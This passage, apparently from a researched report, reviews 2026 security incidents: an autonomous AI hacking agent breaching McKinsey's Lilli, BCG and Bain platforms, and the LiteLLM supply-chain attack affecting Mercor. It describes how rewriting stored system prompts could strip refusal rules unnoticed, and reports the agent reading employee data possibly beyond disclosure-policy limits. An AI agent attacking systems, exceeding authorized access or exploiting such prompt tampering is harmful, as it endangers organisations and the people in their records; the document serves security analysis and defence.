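Jack & Jill does not seem to have published its own statement. Price says the company read a draft of his account, asked for a few changes and agreed that it was factual, but this is only his recollection. The company has not said how long test mode had been on or whether anyone else had used it. It could probably have found traces of earlier misuse by searching its user records for Clerk's test addresses, which have a recognizable form, and checking which of those accounts had joined a client's company.

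## McKinsey's Lilli and the platforms of BCG and Bain, 2026

On 9 March 2026, a day before publishing its account of Jack & Jill, CodeWall announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, the internal AI assistant of the consultancy McKinsey. Similar reports followed about Boston Consulting Group (BCG) on 31 March and Bain & Company on 13 April. McKinsey has confirmed that Lilli had a vulnerability. The amount of data the agent could reach is less certain, because almost every figure comes from CodeWall.

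### What Lilli does

McKinsey built the AI assistant Lilli for its own staff and launched it in 2023, so the firm is both vendor and deployer. *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, by Michael D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, cites McKinsey case studies reporting that 72 percent of the firm used Lilli and that it received more than 500,000 prompts a month. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, staff use Lilli to plan strategy, analyze data and prepare presentations for clients. Their messages are therefore likely to contain information about clients' business.

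Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, described the retrieval store to the news site The Stack in early 2025. McKinsey had used OpenAI's software to turn its documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. When a consultant asks a question, Lilli searches for passages with a similar meaning or the same keywords. A Cohere program then ranks them, a filter removes the less relevant ones, and a language model writes an answer that cites the source documents.

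### Twenty-two endpoints without a login

The only detailed description of the break-in is CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. The agent started on 28 February 2026, the same day as its test of Jack & Jill, with a domain name and no login. On the open internet, it found documentation for Lilli's programming interface that listed more than 200 endpoints and the input each one took. Of these endpoints, 22 did not check who was calling. Many companies publish such documentation on purpose, and it does no harm if every endpoint makes that check.

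One of the 22 endpoints saved users' searches to the database and was open to SQL injection. When the agent sent it a malformed request, the database returned an error message that repeated part of the request. Over fifteen attempts, each error revealed a little more about the hidden database command. Then the endpoint began to return real data, starting with an employee's identifier. The agent also found an insecure direct object reference, the type of flaw that had exposed McHire's records, and combined it with the injection to read individual employees' search histories.

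CodeWall did not publish the requests it sent, so outsiders cannot retrace the attack. D'Angelo thinks the public record still supports the general outline of CodeWall's account. Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, calls the attack chain plausible and technically sound.

A login check on that endpoint would have blocked outsiders, but any of McKinsey's roughly 40,000 employees could still have used the injection. Narrower database rights would have limited the damage in either case, because an endpoint that records searches has to write to the table of searches but doesn't have to read chat messages or change system prompts.

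### How a field name can carry a command

The injection was unusual because McKinsey's programmers had apparently used the standard protection, the parameterized query, but it covered only part of the input. Programs often exchange data in JSON, a text format that pairs a field name with a value. CodeWall says Lilli passed the values to the database separately, as it should, but pasted the field names straight into the command.

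An office program that records lunch orders illustrates the difference. A normal request contains the field name "dish" and the value "tomato soup". The program turns this into a command that means "In today's list, write [value] under dish." The database receives the value separately and treats it only as text to record. If someone orders "soup, then show all salaries", the database stores that whole phrase as the name of the dish and doesn't show any salaries.

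But the program also copied the field name, "dish", from the request into the command. The prankster can leave the value alone and change the field name to "dish, then show all salaries". The placeholder still works, but the command is now "In today's list, write [value] under dish, then show all salaries."

Another placeholder would not help, because a database must have the column name before it can prepare the command. D'Angelo cites OWASP's guidance that placeholders protect values but not the names of tables and columns. The usual repair is a fixed list of permitted names, so the lunch program would accept only "dish" and "drink".

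A scanner can miss this fault because it typically takes a normal request, replaces the values with test text and watches for errors or delays. If it tested the lunch program this way, all the test text would go harmlessly into the placeholder, and the scanner would find nothing wrong. It would have to alter the field names to find the gap, and Kiledjian says most testing tools concentrate on values. CodeWall reports that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, did not detect the fault. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years, though McKinsey did not mention this in its statement.

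### What the large numbers count

The figures that made headlines refer to different things, and none of them is a count of documents that the agent opened.

| CodeWall's figure | What it appears to count | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 46.5 million chat messages | Rows in a database, containing readable text | How many the agent read |
| 728,000 files | File names and download addresses | Whether the addresses worked without another login |
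| 57,000 accounts | User records | How many belonged to current employees |
| 95 configurations | Settings and system prompts for 12 types of model | How many separate system prompts these included |
| 3.68 million document chunks | Passages in the retrieval store | Whether the agent could read their text or only details about the files |

A database query can count a table's rows without returning any of them, so the agent could have obtained these totals while reading very little. Kiledjian notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and that readers can't tell whether the agent retrieved the records or only counted them. CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the faults and judge their extent, but in its list of articles it introduces this one with a promise to reveal what the agent "extracted".

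The file count has caused the most confusion. CodeWall wrote of "728,000 files", including 192,000 PDFs and 93,000 Excel spreadsheets, but went on to describe only their names and download addresses. The Financial Times likewise described a list of file names, and a person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, however, reports that the agent gained access to "728,000 confidential files". File names alone can still do damage, for example by revealing which company a client wants to buy.

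Storing the files separately did not necessarily keep their contents safe. A retrieval store normally keeps the text of each passage so that the model can read it. If Lilli's did, an intruder could have read large parts of the documents without opening the files. CodeWall says the entire knowledge base was readable, and McKinsey has not publicly addressed the point.

The count of 46.5 million messages may also include internal messages that the software generated. At the published rate of 500,000 prompts a month, with one reply to each, reaching that count would take almost four years, and McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. Use may instead have grown well beyond the published rate. The 57,000 accounts exceed McKinsey's headcount of 40,000 to 43,000, so they probably include former employees or test accounts, though CodeWall describes them as "every employee on the platform".

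### System prompts that an intruder could rewrite

According to CodeWall, Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chats. These were the instructions for how the model should answer, how it should cite sources and what it should refuse. An application built this way fetches the stored prompt each time an employee asks a question, so a changed prompt takes effect at once for everyone who uses that configuration. The change does not require a software release, which other programmers would normally review and test.

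CodeWall says that one database command, sent in one web request, would have been enough to change Lilli's prompts. The possible results it lists include slightly altered financial models and answers containing confidential details that a consultant might copy into a client's document. An intruder could also have deleted the rules against disclosing internal data. CodeWall does not report changing any prompt or explain how it established that the agent could. The claim is plausible because the faulty endpoint was meant to write to the database, but permission to add a search record does not necessarily include permission to edit prompts.

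If the prompts were writable, training the model to favor text with the operator's label would have offered no protection, because a rewritten system prompt carries that label. Jack's refusals at Jack & Jill, for example, may have depended on instructions that an intruder with write access could have deleted. D'Angelo adds that such an intruder could also influence answers by changing the details that determine which documents the system retrieves, or the permissions that control whose data it may use.

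It isn't known how well such an attack would have worked on McKinsey's consultants. An instruction to skew every valuation by a few percent might produce inconsistent figures, and a consultant who checked the cited documents could notice. But if an attacker removed a restriction instead, most users would see no strange answers.

Other researchers have reached system prompts through ordinary web faults. The security firm SRLabs describes an AI agent whose web application revealed its system prompt and its administrator's username and password without requiring a login. That fault let outsiders read the prompt, whereas CodeWall claims it could change Lilli's.

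### Whether a changed prompt would leave a trace

CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* accepted this and said nobody would have noticed. The claim is true of some common security tools. A program that monitors a server for altered files or unfamiliar processes would detect neither, because the database would be operating normally.

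Other records could reveal the change. Many databases can keep an audit log of who changed which entry, and most also write changes to a separate log for crash recovery. A backup from the previous week would contain the old prompt. The web server may have recorded the request, and the fifteen failed attempts before the first real data appeared could have left a noticeable run of errors. Unless the intruder restored the original, the altered text would also still be in the database. Kiledjian similarly calls CodeWall's wording too absolute, because detection depends on what the target logs and monitors.

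CodeWall's later report on Bain partly supports the claim. Bain's platform kept an activity log, but stored it in the production database, which the agent could write to. An intruder with that access might have deleted the entries that recorded the attack. Those entries would survive in a log on a separate system that the application's database account cannot change.

A more defensible claim is that many companies would not notice a changed prompt because they don't watch for changes. CodeWall comes close to this when it writes that prompts "rarely" have version histories or monitoring. The security vendor Bastion's *McKinsey's AI Platform Got Hacked* recommends keeping prompts outside the application's database, recording every version, and sending an alert whenever one changes. It also suggests storing a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and recalculating it each time the application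 loads the prompt. If even one letter has changed, the codes will differ. This works only if the intruder can't also replace the stored hash.

### McKinsey's statement

In a statement dated 11 March, McKinsey (2026) said it had promptly confirmed the vulnerability and "fixed the issue within hours". It said an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized third party had accessed client data or clients' confidential information.

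The timing broadly matches CodeWall's account. CodeWall says it reported the faults on 1 March, and that on 2 March McKinsey asked for details, closed all the open endpoints, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. The person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the report arrived at the end of February. If so, the repair came at least a day after the report, and "within hours" would have to be counted from when McKinsey confirmed the fault.

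McKinsey's finding concerns only whether anyone accessed client information. The company did not dispute the number of messages, and it did not say whether anyone had accessed employees' data or whether an intruder could have changed the prompts. CodeWall mostly describes what the agent could have reached. Kiledjian points out that the two accounts could both be true, for example if the agent counted millions of messages but opened only a few, none of which mentioned a client.

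McKinsey did not say which logs the investigators had. They also had little time, as D'Angelo notes that McKinsey had already given The Register the same finding on 9 March, a week after the repair. A week may be enough to trace one agent's requests on a known date, but it is short for ruling out every earlier intruder on a platform that, according to CodeWall, had been running for more than two years.

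Others have overstated or understated McKinsey's finding. *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that "no client data was compromised", which presents a lack of evidence as a fact. Wharton writes that McKinsey found no client data access "beyond the researcher's test", though McKinsey's finding explicitly covered the researcher.

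Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended his article and agreed on the publication date. This would answer part of Kiledjian's complaint that nine days between discovery and publication was too short. McKinsey probably also had a chance to object to the figures, but this does not confirm them, because a company may leave a number unchallenged for many reasons.

CodeWall had the same commercial interest in a dramatic result here as it did in the Jack & Jill case. Its founder told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* lists the three consultancies as demonstrations of the product. McKinsey's confirmation makes it very likely that the fault was real, but the evidence for the scale of the exposure comes largely from CodeWall.

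### Whether a disclosure policy permits such a test

McKinsey publishes a disclosure policy through HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws. Price told The Stack that, in CodeWall's view, following this policy "counts as explicit authorization". Kiledjian writes that such a policy does not give blanket permission to explore a production database, and that nobody has confirmed that it covered Lilli. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) describes the program as an invitation to test "designated" systems, but does not say whether Lilli was one of them.

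The permission is usually a *safe harbor*, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. HackerOne explains that a safe harbor covers only the systems that the program explicitly includes. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* also ask researchers to make a good-faith effort not to access other users' data. Reading individual employees' search histories is hard to reconcile with this request, unless the agent stopped after a record or two. CodeWall told the Financial Times that the agent automatically stopped trying to access files once it had discovered the faults.

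BCG's terms are stricter, at least as they stood in September 2026. Researchers must stop testing a fault as soon as they have identified it, must not access third parties' data, and must declare that they have not accessed personal data of BCG's customers or users. CodeWall's agent cataloged several datasets that BCG had licensed from other companies, along with the names of BCG employees. If the same terms applied in March, this probably went beyond what they allowed. A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it, so BCG's promise not to sue would not stop a data supplier or a person in the records from suing.

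A researcher can often show how serious a fault is with the names of a few tables and one harmless record, and leave the full inventory to the company. If the researcher stops at the first error message, the company may not be able to judge how urgent the fault is, since an endpoint that reveals clients' acquisition plans needs attention sooner than one that reveals office addresses.

McKinsey has not publicly accused CodeWall of anything, and in its statement it refers to Price as a security researcher. This may mean McKinsey was content with the outcome, but it doesn't show that the company authorized the test beforehand. Price said he asked for safe harbor when he reported the fault, which suggests he did not assume he would be protected.

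CodeWall also writes that the agent suggested McKinsey as a target "autonomously", and Kiledjian worries about who is responsible when software selects the targets. Price's account to The Stack suggests the choice was less autonomous. He had asked a model for high-profile organizations with public disclosure policies, and it named McKinsey, but a person set those criteria and started the attack.

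### BCG's X Portal

Getting into BCG's system was simpler. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* says that on 12 March 2026 the agent found public documentation for 372 endpoints on X Portal, a site for BCG's data and AI tools. Most required a login, but one accepted complete database commands from anyone and returned the results. The agent needed no SQL injection because the endpoint was designed to run commands. BCG had presumably intended it for its own analysts and failed to require a login.

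The endpoint gave access to a 131-terabyte data warehouse with 3.17 trillion rows, mostly bought from data suppliers. CodeWall lists 553 million job histories, 3 billion purchase receipts, and pay data that included the compensation of BCG's senior partners. It also found the names of 399 BCG employees alongside the cases they were working on. The endpoint's account could change data as well as read it, so an intruder could have falsified the figures consultants base their advice on.

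The row count is a poor measure of how many people the data concerned. One table had 8.7 billion records of employees joining and leaving companies, more than the number of people alive, because it repeated the information every month. Rows averaged about 41 bytes, roughly half a line of text, although compression may partly explain the small size. CodeWall does not claim to have copied the warehouse, which would have taken about twelve days over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

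AI played almost no part in BCG's exposure. A reporting tool without AI would have been just as exposed if it had the same open endpoint. The reachable data included a trial project in which BCG had used an OpenAI model to sort some 26,000 companies into categories, but CodeWall describes no chatbot or system prompt.

BCG fixed the fault on 14 March, within 48 hours of the first report, and declined to comment for CodeWall's article. Its reply is available only second-hand, in Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026), an apparently automated summary of a Financial Times report. According to the summary, BCG said that it fixed the problem within hours and that the fault affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymized, public data. The summary gets the date of the Bain disclosure wrong by more than two years, so its wording may be unreliable. If the summary is accurate,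 BCG's account contradicts CodeWall's, which described licensed data and named employees. BCG and CodeWall could settle this by publishing a list of the tables with the contents removed, but neither seems to have done so.

### Bain's Pyxis

Pyxis helps part of Bain's private equity practice assess companies a client may want to buy. According to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, Pyxis has a chatbot for analyzing an outside supplier's data on billions of consumer purchases.

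CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports that the agent got in with a username and password that Bain had mistakenly left in the JavaScript code for Pyxis, which any visitor can read because it runs in the visitor's browser. The agent found them within 18 minutes. Once logged in, it found an endpoint that was open to SQL injection and returned data inside error messages. The database account behind that endpoint could read and change 11 databases.

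They contained 159 billion rows of purchases with pseudonyms in place of customers' names. The agent also reached 9,989 conversations with the chatbot, including some by employees of Bain's clients. One of these employees had asked how many customers one company had lost to another. Such a question can be sensitive even if the answer comes from purchased data, because a competitor could learn from it what the client is worried about.

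The most dangerous find was probably the activity log. It contained 36,869 access tokens, each valid for a year and listed next to its owner's email address. With one of these, an intruder could have acted as that employee on Pyxis without a password. CodeWall also found an endpoint that could create new accounts. Changing the published password would not have locked out an intruder who was already using a token or a new account, so Bain also needed to cancel the tokens and look for unfamiliar accounts. CodeWall says Bain replaced the password on 18 March, a day after the report, and had repaired everything by 19 March. It does not say whether Bain canceled the tokens.

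AI was more involved at Bain than at BCG, though not in the break-in. Anyone with a login could read the conversations and the chatbot's 18,621-character system prompt, which described Bain's methods and the layout of its database. CodeWall says an intruder could also have run eight language models on the production data. It does not claim that the agent manipulated the chatbot or could have rewritten the prompt.

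Bain's reply, too, is available only through summaries of the Financial Times report. AI Directory writes that Bain brought in outside specialists, resolved the issue quickly and disagreed with how CodeWall had described the platform and the size of the problem. Rankiteo reports Bain's statement that Pyxis runs separately from Bain's main client systems and stores no proprietary data. The claim about proprietary data would be consistent with purchased transaction data, but it fits less well with nearly 10,000 conversations that included clients' questions.

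### What two hours and $20 buy

Price told The Stack that the attack on Lilli took two hours and cost $20 in language model fees. If so, an attacker no longer needs a particular reason to examine a company. Trying a thousand companies at that price would cost $20,000, less than many firms pay for a single professional security test.

Large companies are especially vulnerable to this kind of search. The agent found thousands of web addresses and services belonging to BCG. Nearly all were properly secured, but it needed only one that was not. If a company runs 1,000 services and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A human tester with two weeks will probably concentrate on the systems that look important, while an agent can try them all.

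But $20 is the cost of one successful run. The useful figure is the cost per fault found, which is the cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. If one run in fifty finds a serious fault, each find costs $1,000. CodeWall has not said how many companies its agent examined without result. Its three successes at three consultancies don't show how often runs succeed, because the agent chose BCG and Bain for their similarity to McKinsey, and CodeWall would have had little reason to write about a failure. The $20 also leaves out the cost of developing the agent and the time Price spent checking and reporting its findings.

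The two-hour figure is also uncertain. Kiledjian notes that extracting data through blind SQL injection, where the attacker cannot see the results directly, is usually slow. He thinks the detailed error messages may have sped it up, but says CodeWall has not published enough to support the claim of full database access in that time. The figures also do not show that the work required AI. CodeWall says any scanner could have found Bain's published password. Lilli's field names are a better example of work that may have needed AI, since an ordinary scanner missed them.

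Evidence from elsewhere makes it believable that faults can be found cheaply. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) writes that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can find software faults, work out how to exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks on their own. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how the security company Wiz had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search the code of LiteLLM, which many companies use to send requests to language models. Claude Code found two faults that together could let an outsider take over a server. Wiz's researchers had told it what kind of weakness to look for, so the search was not fully autonomous.

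Defenders can run the same searches, and they also have the source code and permission to use it. Someone still has to repair each fault, which can take far longer than finding it. When Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet, 9.6 percent either accepted the default master key or required no login, which their owners could have corrected without an AI agent.

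## Mercor and the tampered LiteLLM library, 2026

In March 2026 criminals inserted code that steals passwords and keys into LiteLLM, a software library that many companies use to connect their applications to language models. A week later Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that the attack had affected it. By then the extortion group Lapsus$ was auctioning what it described as more than four terabytes of Mercor's data. Unlike the McHire, Jack & Jill and consultancy cases, which all began with a researcher reporting a fault, this one began with a criminal attack. As far as anyone has reported, the attackers never had to manipulate a language model.

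### What Mercor and LiteLLM do

Mercor started in 2023 as a hiring platform that matched freelance programmers in India with American companies. It now recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists, whose knowledge AI laboratories use to train and test their models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers. Someone who stole Mercor's files could learn who these experts are, and possibly what a laboratory is trying to teach its next model.

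LiteLLM is a library that lets programmers send requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers without writing separate code for each. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites 95 million downloads in the month before the attack.

Model providers identify a paying customer by a secret key, so an application that uses five providers needs five keys. Programs commonly read these keys from environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. These variables often also hold the database password and the keys to the company's cloud account, and any library loaded into the program can read them all. An attacker who tampers with LiteLLM can therefore expect to find valuable keys on most machines that run it, which is less likely with a library for drawing charts.

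### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's publishing token

The attack began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for security problems. Many developers run it automatically in their build process, the steps that test new code and package it for release. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that in late February attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build process on GitHub and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its keys, but missed some, which still worked.

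On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' builds on GitHub, so that the labels pointed to tampered code. Builds that used those labels received malware even if their configuration had not changed in years. The malware collected keys before the real scan ran, so developers saw the results they expected. The Trivy team contained the attack after about three hours, but on 22 March the attackers got back in and published two more malicious copies.

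The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacking cloud systems. Aqua Security notes that someone else could have planted the name, but finds the attribution plausible because the methods resemble those the group used before.

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their own code. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Krrish Dholakia and Ishaan Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, say that the build did not specify an exact version of Trivy and ran every step in one shared environment, which held the access tokens for publishing new releases. A scanner only needs to read the code, so it should never have had access to those tokens. Their current understanding is that the tokens were stolen through Trivy. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers download Python libraries, gives the same cause in its *Incident Report* (2026).

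The attackers used the stolen token to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so reviewing it there would not have revealed the tampering. To detect it, a user would have had to compare the downloaded package with the public code.

### Two malicious versions on 24 March

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI on 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* and a law firm that investigated the breach for possible plaintiffs both date the incident to 27 March. That date is wrong for LiteLLM, but it may come from the same campaign's attack on a second Python library, Telnyx, which Datadog Security Labs report was reached on 27 March.

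In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, which companies use as a central gateway for requests to models. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, including during installation. Installing this version was enough to compromise a machine, even if none of its programs ever used LiteLLM.

Both versions searched for environment variables, cloud keys, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. They sent what they found to internet addresses that imitated those of LiteLLM and Checkmarx, a security company.

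A programming error exposed the attack. The start-up file in 1.82.8 launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and this repeated until the computer was overloaded. It happened to a machine at the AI company FutureSearch, which traced the cause. FutureSearch was the first to report it to PyPI, according to the company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion on GitHub, and someone using the owner's account closed it as "not planned". Without the error, the malware would probably have stayed available for longer.

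LiteLLM's notice says the two versions were available for "about 40 minutes" before PyPI quarantined them. Much of the press repeated this figure, but it is probably too low. Forty minutes would have ended at about 11:20, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48. PyPI gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. NHS Digital gives 13:38 as the time of the quarantine, which would mean the versions were available for almost three hours. PyPI imposed the quarantine itself, so its figure deserves the most trust. A company that checked only installations from the first 40 minutes could have missed an infected machine, although LiteLLM told users to check everything installed up to 16:00.

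### How automatic installation multiplied the victims

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Few of these can have involved a person who decided to upgrade. A software project lists the libraries it needs, and if the list names LiteLLM without specifying a version, the installer fetches the newest one. Companies' build systems run such installations on fresh machines many times a day. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in the time the malware was available. The 119,000 downloads are about 46 percent of that, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of installations take the newest version.

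FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports a lower count of 46,996 downloads, but it covers only the first 46 minutes. Neither count is the number of victims, because one company's build system may download the same library dozens of times in an hour.

Some companies installed LiteLLM without choosing to, because it comes with other libraries that depend on it, including frameworks for building AI agents. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, 88 percent of which would have allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

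Developers can prevent this by *pinning*, which means naming the exact version they want. A project pinned to LiteLLM 1.80.0 still received that version on 24 March. LiteLLM also distributes its gateway as a ready-made package with pinned libraries, and customers who used that package were not affected. However, the company had not pinned the scanner in its own build system.

A version number alone isn't always enough, as the redirected Trivy labels showed. A stronger method is to record the file's hash, the same kind of code that can reveal an altered system prompt, and have the installer reject any file that doesn't match. For components on GitHub, developers can pin the identifier of one exact state of the code, which, unlike a label, an attacker cannot redirect.

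A pinned project doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates the list, so PyPI also recommends a *cooldown*, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. Three days would have been more than long enough for LiteLLM and for Telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes. Urgent fixes need an exception, which some update tools make by default. If everyone waited three days, fewer people would run a new version early enough to notice something wrong, as FutureSearch did. Researchers who scan new uploads for malware would still find some, but probably not as much.

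### Replacing stolen keys

Once a machine had installed the malware, pinning the library to a safe version or deleting it could no longer protect the machine's keys, because the thieves already had copies. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to assume that every key on a machine that installed a malicious version has been stolen.

Victims had little time to replace their stolen keys. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that TeamPCP used a program to test which stolen keys still worked. Within 24 hours of a successful test, the group was exploring the victim's cloud account. A company that learned of the problem on the evening of 24 March and replaced its most powerful keys overnight might have kept the thieves out, but one that waited for a full investigation probably would not have.

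Replacing keys sooner could also have stopped the attack before it reached Mercor. If the Trivy team had canceled every exposed key on 1 March, the attackers would have lost the access they used on 19 March. Aqua Security published guidance for Trivy's users on 20 March, but LiteLLM's publishing token still worked on 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack. LiteLLM's developers may not have realized they were affected. Their build did not specify a version of Trivy, so they would have had to search old logs to learn which one it had used.

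LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a system in which a project's approved build process receives a short-lived token for each release and stores no permanent one. FutureSearch's claim that this "would have prevented" the attack may be too strong. The attackers could not have uploaded from their own computers with a stolen permanent token, but a tampered scanner running in the same environment as the publishing step might still be able to misuse a short-lived token before it expires. LiteLLM's decision to run scans and releases in separate environments addresses that risk.

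### The wider campaign

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, and a careful programmer can avoid those. TeamPCP instead put malicious code into genuine packages that people already trusted. It could then use the keys it stole from one project's developers to tamper with the next project, and PyPI expects these attacks to continue as long as they yield new keys.

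Before the group reached LiteLLM, it had tampered with Trivy, tools from Checkmarx and JavaScript packages. An attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, followed at the end of March. Google and the security company Elastic attributed it to a suspected North Korean group. Hartman notes that the Axios attackers had used the kind of long-lived publishing token that TeamPCP's malware collects, but nobody had established where they got it.

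Hartman calls Mercor the first organization to officially acknowledge being a victim of the campaign. Lapsus$ had released data it attributed to the drug company AstraZeneca, which had made no official statement by 1 April. The software maker ownCloud disclosed that the Trivy attack had affected its build system but said no customer data was compromised.

### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claims

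Lapsus$ listed Mercor on its website on Monday 30 March, and Mercor confirmed the incident the next day. The company said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM, that its security team had acted promptly to contain the incident, and that outside forensics experts were helping it investigate. It did not say what data the intruders took. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about the Lapsus$ claims.

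Mercor could hardly have counted the other victims, so "thousands" is at best an estimate, though the number of downloads makes it believable. The figure also makes the incident look like an industry-wide accident, although companies that had pinned the library escaped it.

Lapsus$ claims to have 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. These figures add up to slightly more than four terabytes, but they come only from the group, which was selling the data. At 40 bytes a line, 939 gigabytes of source code would be over 23 billion lines, far more than a three-year-old startup could have written. If the figure is genuine, most of the data must be other files stored with the code, such as datasets or old copies.

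The group also published samples. According to Nolan, TechCrunch saw what appeared to be internal Slack messages, records from a ticketing system and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If these are authentic, someone took data from Mercor, but they give little indication of how much, and they don't show that the thieves had passports or clients' training data. Nolan says reports that the theft exposed customers' datasets and secret AI projects are unconfirmed.

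### How the thieves may have reached the data

The public evidence does not fully show how the attack on LiteLLM led to the theft. Hartman calls the breach a direct consequence of the compromised library, but Mercor confirmed only that the attack had affected it and that a security incident had followed. The company did not publicly say which machine installed the library, what keys that machine held, or how anyone used them.

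The best clue is a report, relayed by Hartman, that the intruders got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, whose VPN software connects a company's computers in a private network over the internet. Lapsus$ also listed Tailscale data among the items for sale. The malware may have found the credential on a developer's computer or a build machine, and TeamPCP may then have passed it to Lapsus$. Wiz researchers say the two groups had recently begun to work together, which supports this explanation. From inside the private network, an intruder could have reached databases and file stores that were closed to the public internet.

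However, Lapsus$ was known for tricking employees out of their passwords long before this campaign, and it could have obtained the credential that way. The listing appeared six days after the malicious versions, which makes the LiteLLM route more likely but doesn't prove it. Mercor's investigators could probably settle the matter by comparing when the malware ran with when the first suspicious login occurred.

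If the thieves did use a VPN credential, Mercor could have limited the damage even after installing the malware. Its network could have given each machine access only to the systems it needed, and a machine that builds software rarely needs access to applicants' passports. Companies faced a similar problem in 2025 when attackers stole access tokens from their sales chatbot supplier.

### Meta, the contractors and the courts

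Meta paused its work with Mercor in early April while it investigated the incident. Wired reported the pause, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, and a Meta spokesperson later confirmed it to The Wall Street Journal. AI laboratories guard their training methods closely, and a supplier that works for several of them could expose one laboratory's methods to the others. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, and the article's headline said that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. It is unclear whether Meta has since returned.

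The contractors have more to fear from a leak than the company's clients do, because they can't replace their faces or voices the way a company can replace a stolen key. A video interview together with a passport could help an impostor pass an online identity check. Mercor said it would contact customers and contractors directly "as appropriate". On 9 April the law firm Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe wrote in its *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) that Mercor had not reported the attack to state attorneys general. The firm was looking for clients and gave the wrong date for the attack, so its claim may be unreliable. In late April Mercor said it was informing affected groups as its investigation produced findings. It has apparently not published how many people were affected.

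Contractors began to sue on 1 April, one day after the confirmation. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions that month in the federal court for Northern California. One, filed by Lisa Gill of Hawaii, alleges that the breach exposed the data of more than 40,000 people, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports at least seven suits by 23 April.

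The plaintiffs allege that the stolen material included recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Some of their claims do not depend on the breach. They accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients, and of training AI models on candidates' interviews. One suit includes a claim that Mercor's handling of background checks broke federal rules. Mercor told the newspaper that it strongly disputes the "speculative claims in these lawsuits" and that it complies with all relevant laws.

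A case in Texas also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve Technologies, a compliance company, as defendants, according to the website ComplianceHub.Wiki. The claim against LiteLLM's maker may be hard to win, because open-source licenses usually disclaim liability for defects. If the claim failed, the users of a free library would bear the whole cost of an attack on its publisher. It is unclear whether any of the cases has led to a ruling or settlement, or whether a regulator has reached a finding.

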